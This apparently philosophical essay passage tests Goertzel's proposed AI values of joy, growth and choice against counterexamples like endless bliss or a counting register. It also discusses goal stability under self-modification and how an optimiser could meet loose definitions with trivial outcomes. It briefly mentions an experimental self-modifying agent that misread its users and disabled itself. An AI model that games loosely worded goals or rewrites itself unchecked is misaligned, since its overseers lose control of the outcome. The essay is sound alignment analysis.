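Suppose a visitor finds the blissful universe and can painlessly switch it off, leaving nothing. If the future is bad in itself, she has a reason to do so, but it is hard to see what that reason could be when the minds feel wonderful and nobody suffers. Now suppose she can instead give them curiosity, friends and real work without changing their bliss. She could easily think she ought to do this and also that switching them off would be terrible. She would then think the blissful future is good but much worse than it could be. For example, she might value an empty universe at 0, the blissful one at 100 and the improved one at 1,000.

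If the three values are meant to rank futures, the critic needs only the claim about waste. In his email, Goertzel asks for "more" positive experience and "more" growth. This compares situations, and a comparison can be wrong even when both situations are good. Suppose one future has 1,000 units of joy and 50 of growth from the register. Another has 950 of joy, because mathematics is sometimes frustrating, and 50 of growth from the mathematics. If the two have equal choice and both kinds of growth count the same, the first future ranks higher. A critic can call this ranking a mistake without thinking the bliss is worthless. She only has to think that having mathematics instead of the count is worth more than the extra 50 units of joy.

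A hedonist would rank the futures as Goertzel's values do. This doesn't help Goertzel much, because the hedonist prefers the first future only for its extra joy, and cares about growth and choice only when they make someone feel better.

Pearce, a negative utilitarian, would reject the complaint about waste for a different reason. He says negative utilitarians believe that all ethical duties end once suffering has gone. On that view, nobody has a duty to add mathematics to the counterexample, because nobody in it suffers. But a future can be worse than another even if nobody in it suffers, since the people who would have lived in the better one may never exist. Pearce suggests converting only the distant universe to utilitronium, and expects objectors to care about this no more than about a rock on the far side of the Moon, but they might care more if the same matter could have supported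 a million civilisations.

Someone unsure whether hedonism is true should still prefer the richer future if it has just as much joy, because the two futures are equally good if hedonism is true and the richer one is probably better if it is false. The choice is harder if including mathematics means losing 50 units of joy. For someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that hedonism is false, mathematics would have to be worth more than 500 units in that case to make up for the loss, assuming the units mean the same on both views. She would also have to consider that permanent bliss makes a mistake very hard to correct, because minds that already feel as good as possible have little reason to look for one.

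## Whether the values can be tightened without losing their generality

A defender of joy, growth and choice can reply that the count isn't real growth and the menu isn't real choice. Most people would probably agree, but this reply changes the values. If growth means any increase in pattern, machines can produce it through something pointless, such as repeated coin tosses. If it means worthwhile growth, the word "worthwhile" rules out such cases, but the three values don't explain what is worthwhile.

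Adding a word like "worthwhile" would exclude the counterexamples to almost any value. "Worthwhile size", for example, would exclude the register too. One could even drop joy, growth and choice and aim only at a worthwhile future. The three values would still suggest where to look for worth, but that wouldn't help a mind that couldn't recognise worth when it found it.

Goertzel used a similar argument himself in the 2004 essay, where he criticises an ethic based on Yudkowsky's idea of humaneness, which is roughly what people wish they were. He doubts that these wishes are always good. His example is belief in God, which most people value but he would rather not pass on to machines. Basing the ethic on what people would wish to be if they were wiser would require a definition of "wiser", and he points out that this takes an ethical standard beyond what humans are or wish they were. Defining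 "worthwhile growth" takes an outside standard for the same reason.

The defender can escape the dilemma only by giving a stricter definition that is descriptive rather than evaluative. "Growth in what minds know" is one such definition. It excludes a register that no mind has heard of, and whether a mind knows more than it did yesterday is a matter of fact. The dilemma holds only if every descriptive definition lets in some other trivial case, as most of the formal measures of complexity did.

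### What survives when an AI rewrites itself

Goertzel avoids detail because an AI that keeps rewriting itself may lose some of its goals, and he thinks abstract principles are the most likely to last. He considers "Don't kill humans", like "Don't eat yellow snow", too specific to survive. He calls this an intuition and bets that experiments on simple self-modifying systems will confirm it.

Goertzel also thinks that joy, growth and choice may be attractors, states that a changing system tends to reach from many starting points, as a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. A system stays in a strict attractor forever, but he also allows a looser kind that is only likely to last, or that changes slowly. He argues that new patterns generate further patterns, so growth leads to more growth. Evolution has also produced creatures with stronger wills, and with more joy if humans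 can feel more of it than trilobites could. He leaves open what happens when two attractors conflict.

Even if Goertzel is right, his argument favours anything simple that keeps itself going, good or bad. He accepts this for the lust for power, which he expects would persist through self-modification because it is simple and abstract. The same reasoning would favour adding one to a number, which is even simpler.

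If an AI keeps the abstract part of growth, an increase in pattern, but loses the human sense of which patterns are worth having, it is left with the loose definition that caused the trouble. A defender who adds "worthwhile" to the definition brings back the human sense that Goertzel expects an AI to lose.

Goertzel could appeal to the "related groundings" that he expected the values to gain, but the strength of that defence depends largely on how closely these would resemble the human ones. The LessWrong page *value deathism* suggests that people who don't mind the world being optimised for values other than their own usually expect their successors to understand the same values better. If that is what Goertzel expects, few people would object. But the idea of a related grounding doesn't rule out later minds applying the word "growth" to a register.

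Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, looks for mathematical conditions under which goals persist. A metagoal is a goal about how the system's other goals may change. Some of his metagoals aim to keep the top-level goals fixed and others only to slow their change. Several rely on the contraction mapping theorem. Let F be the rule that turns one version of a system into the next, and let d measure how far apart two versions are. Suppose there is a number c below 1 such that, for all versions x and y,

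d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y)

Given some technical conditions, repeated rewriting then converges on a single version that F leaves unchanged. If c is one half and the first rewrite moves the system 8 units, the next moves it at most 4, then 2, then 1, and so on, so the total movement never exceeds 16 units.

The theorem shows that the system settles down, but not that the result is good. A system devoted to counting could easily meet the condition. The system also reaches the same final version from every starting point, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to choose an AI's values. For the initial goals to matter, the condition must hold only within some region around them. Slowing the change doesn't limit how far the system can move in total, so an AI could still get from mathematics to counting through a thousand small revisions of what it means by growth.

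Goertzel only sketches his proofs, and he writes that no general and realistic method will fully solve the problem. In his debate with Shapira, he said he had convinced himself mathematically that a beneficial superintelligence could probably keep its goals, partly because it could simulate a change to its code before making it. He couldn't show this for systems near the human level. His team's OmegaCLAW, an experimental agent that rewrites its own code, sometimes badly misinterprets what its users want. It has also disabled itself, so it now tests changes on a clone first.

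### Mickey Mouse and stupid goals

Perhaps no real superintelligence would ever want the register. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) argued about a similar case, a machine that wants to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. At the time, Luke Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, which studied the safety of advanced AI.

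Goertzel called this goal stupid and somehow out of harmony with the cosmos. Muehlhauser couldn't see what that meant. Both men had defined intelligence as skill in achieving goals, whatever the goals are, and a machine could pursue this one with great skill. Muehlhauser suspected that "stupid" only meant that the goal conflicted with Goertzel's own.

Goertzel then offered a rough test: a goal is stupid if a highly intelligent system, free to interact with the universe and revise its top-level goals in the light of experience, would be very unlikely to end up with it. He added that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so real minds probably run partly on processes that serve no explicit goal, and may drift from some goals towards others. Muehlhauser thought the machine would probably keep its goal, because giving it up would mean fewer Mickey Mouses, which is a worse outcome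 by the standard of that goal.

Endless counting would presumably fail Goertzel's test, though nobody can run it yet. But the test adds a separate standard. If the register is bad because experienced minds wouldn't settle on it, then growth is at best a prediction of what they would settle on. Drift also threatens good goals as much as silly ones, since if explicit goals don't wholly govern a mind, joy, growth and choice don't either. Goertzel's argument works only if minds drift away from Mickey Mouse but stay close to the three values. That is the claim that the values are attractors, so the point about drift can't also be evidence for it.

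The same disagreement came up in 2026, when Shapira pressed Goertzel on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Shapira separated three claims: that a brilliant mind with terrible values is possible, that such minds are common among possible minds, and that people will build one. Goertzel thought the first was probably true and wasn't sure about the second. He said that what matters is what people build, and that nobody is picking minds at random. He compared worrying about random minds to worrying that a random child won't love him, when he has raised his own children in a specific way.

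Nobody would set out to build a machine that counts forever, like the register, but somebody might build a system that earns rewards for new pattern, as Goertzel once planned to, and find out what the reward favours only after the system has become powerful. The comparison with children is also weaker for boredom than for love, since children need no lessons in boredom and an AI may never feel it. Goertzel agreed with Shapira that children have a built-in capacity for compassion and that an AI's designers would have to provide something similar. He wanted to place the system well inside the "attractor basin" of compassionate minds. That is sensible, but it means choosing the starting values carefully instead of relying on abstract ones to lead to the rest.

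### A literal genie and fragile values

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine an AI with no common sense as an unstoppable genie. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what it is told. The genie announces that it will return in fifty years, collect a consistent set of moral principles and enforce them throughout the universe forever. If nobody has principles ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone describes to it.

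If the genie is told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each running an endless loop of the most pleasant experience there is. If it is told to satisfy human desires, it may find it easier to rewire people so that they want only to lie on the ground, which everyone can do at once. People's existing desires are inconsistent, and some people can get what they want only if others don't.

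Muehlhauser and Helm don't discuss joy, growth and choice, but their Golem Genie would presumably keep the loop of pleasure and add the most trivial growth and choice that fit the wording, in whatever amounts the rule for combining them required. Goertzel could fairly say that he never wrote for a Golem Genie, since he wanted people to teach the AI and to judge its ethical system as a whole. The genie is still a useful check on wording, because it shows how much the wording relies on the reader's good sense.

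Yudkowsky argues more generally in *Value is Fragile* that human value has several dimensions, and that losing just one could leave the future worth nothing. For example, minds that never got bored might replay a single ideal experience forever. A future could also seem to flourish but contain nobody conscious to enjoy it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this claim in his essay series on otherness and control. The closest thing to a formal argument he has found is extremal Goodhart, a variant of the idea that a measure tends to stop working once people aim at it. Two standards can agree in familiar cases but disagree in extreme ones. On Earth, a town with more new pattern probably has more music, science and conversation. But a powerful optimiser searches all possible arrangements of matter, and the one with the most new pattern may contain none of these.

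Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight, since someone still has to explain when and why the two standards diverge. He also notes that it proves too much. People's values differ, and some of his friends would be happy with endless repeated bliss or with life on an experience machine. If every small difference were fatal under extreme optimisation, these friends would be as dangerous to Yudkowsky as an AI that wanted only paperclips. One could even distrust one's future self, who might read a book and change slightly. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would produce a far better outcome than the paperclip AI would.

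The counterexample requires only that at least one gap in the definitions of the three values leads to a bad outcome, and it may be possible to close such gaps one at a time. If value were so fragile that every gap did this, only a perfect repair would help.

### Three repairs

A defender could respond to the counterexample by defining the values more strictly, adding more values, or leaving the definitions loose and relying on a wise interpreter.

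| Repair | What it excludes | What it assumes | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter definition: minds must gain knowledge, intelligence and self-awareness | The separate version, and the other two once counting teaches nothing | That someone can measure these gains | Endless training in a useless skill |
| Longer list, with friendship and understanding added | Minds alone with their bliss | That the list is complete and each item resists token versions | A daily greeting between strangers |
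| Wise interpreter | Whatever the interpreter finds worthless | That the interpreter judges well and goes on doing so | Repeated bliss, if the interpreter approves of it |

Goertzel reached the stricter definition in the table during his exchange with Smigrodzki. The register does not meet it, because watching numbers go by makes nobody more intelligent. The machines could still meet it by training each mind to multiply slightly longer numbers every day, forever. That is a poor way to spend eternity, but it is better than the register, since the minds now do something and get better at it. So each round of tightening may leave a trivial case that is less bad than the last. An optimiser looks for the easiest future to produce that fits the definition, so what matters is how bad that future is. A definition can improve in this respect without being perfect, so Muehlhauser and Helm may be too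 gloomy here when they compare moral theory to a merry-go-round on which every new theory meets a new counterexample.

Before he proposed joy, growth and choice, Goertzel set out a longer list of general values in a 2002 essay. He hoped future AIs would hold these values, but admitted that they were imprecise and would often contradict each other. Ten values can conflict in 45 pairs, compared with three pairs for three values. A longer list also gives the machines more to provide, but not necessarily anything better. They can add one greeting a day for friendship and one new digit of pi for understanding. The list helps most when its items restrict each other. If friends must really understand one another, for example, a daily greeting no longer counts as friendship. And if Yudkowsky is right that losing a single dimension can ruin the future, a long list with one item missing might be no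 safer than a list of three.

Adding more values to the list reduces generality more than using the stricter definition does. Knowledge and intelligence make sense for almost any mind, but friendship may mean nothing to a mind that can merge with its neighbours at will.

Relying on an interpreter keeps the three values as abstract as Goertzel wanted. Muehlhauser and Helm similarly recommend theories on which value depends on what people would want under better conditions, such as fuller information. Goertzel seems sympathetic to this approach. In 2021, he wrote that advanced self-modifying AIs, with the right design and education, should reach a "reflective ethics" beyond what human brains allow, but that they would need to grow up pursuing broadly beneficial goals and not the interests of particular parties. In the Cosmist manifesto, he treats every belief as open to revision through thought,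 dialogue and experience, which presumably includes beliefs about what growth is.

An interpreter like that would probably laugh at the register. But Goertzel's objection to "wiser humans" applies here too, since choosing a wise interpreter takes some standard of wisdom. In 2004 he suggested that an AI guided by Voluntary Joyous Growth could help humanity become wiser. The AI would then need wisdom to interpret the values it was relying on to produce wisdom. This circle isn't necessarily vicious, because people often use their judgements about particular cases to correct their principles, and their principles to correct those judgements. Rawls called this process reflective equilibrium, and Goertzel takes it as a model for AI in his 2024 paper.

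But the process doesn't have to lead everyone to the same conclusion. Carlsmith's friends could reflect carefully and still see nothing wrong with repeated bliss. If one of them were the interpreter, the machines could keep everyone in bliss. If the outcome depends entirely on who interprets the values, the choice of interpreter matters more than whether the list is "joy, growth and choice" or something else.

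### A principled reply or a redefinition

Saying that the count is "not real growth" can sound like cheating. Someone might claim that no sensible person likes liquorice, meet one who does, and decide that she can't be sensible after all. The defender does the same if the only reason for excluding the count is that it is a counterexample to the three values.

But people often clarify a word without cheating. A father asks how his daughter has grown during a year abroad, and her aunt says that she has put on three kilos. He can answer that this isn't what he meant. He had a meaning in mind before the aunt replied, and it would also settle other cases, such as whether learning Portuguese counts.

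Goertzel can give a similar reply. He stated his fear of losing mind and life just before he gave the loose definition. A count that no mind perceives does not address that fear, so he has a principled reason to exclude the separate version. But he would then have to stop counting new patterns in lifeless parts of the universe as growth in their own right, although his 2004 definition includes them.

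The enjoyed version is harder to exclude on these grounds because its minds are alive and nothing has dissolved them. To exclude it, Goertzel has to say that minds should develop as well as survive, which the account he worked out with Smigrodzki already requires. He wrote that account without this counterexample in mind, and it applies to software and aliens as easily as to people, so this much tightening loses little generality.

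The machines can then offer their endless lessons in multiplication. Each mind learns something every day and becomes a little more capable, so the stricter definition seems to allow the lessons. If the defender says this isn't real development either, he needs a reason he could have given before he heard about the lessons. If his reason is that the skill is useless, it also rules out learning the cello, which is useless in a world where machines do everything.
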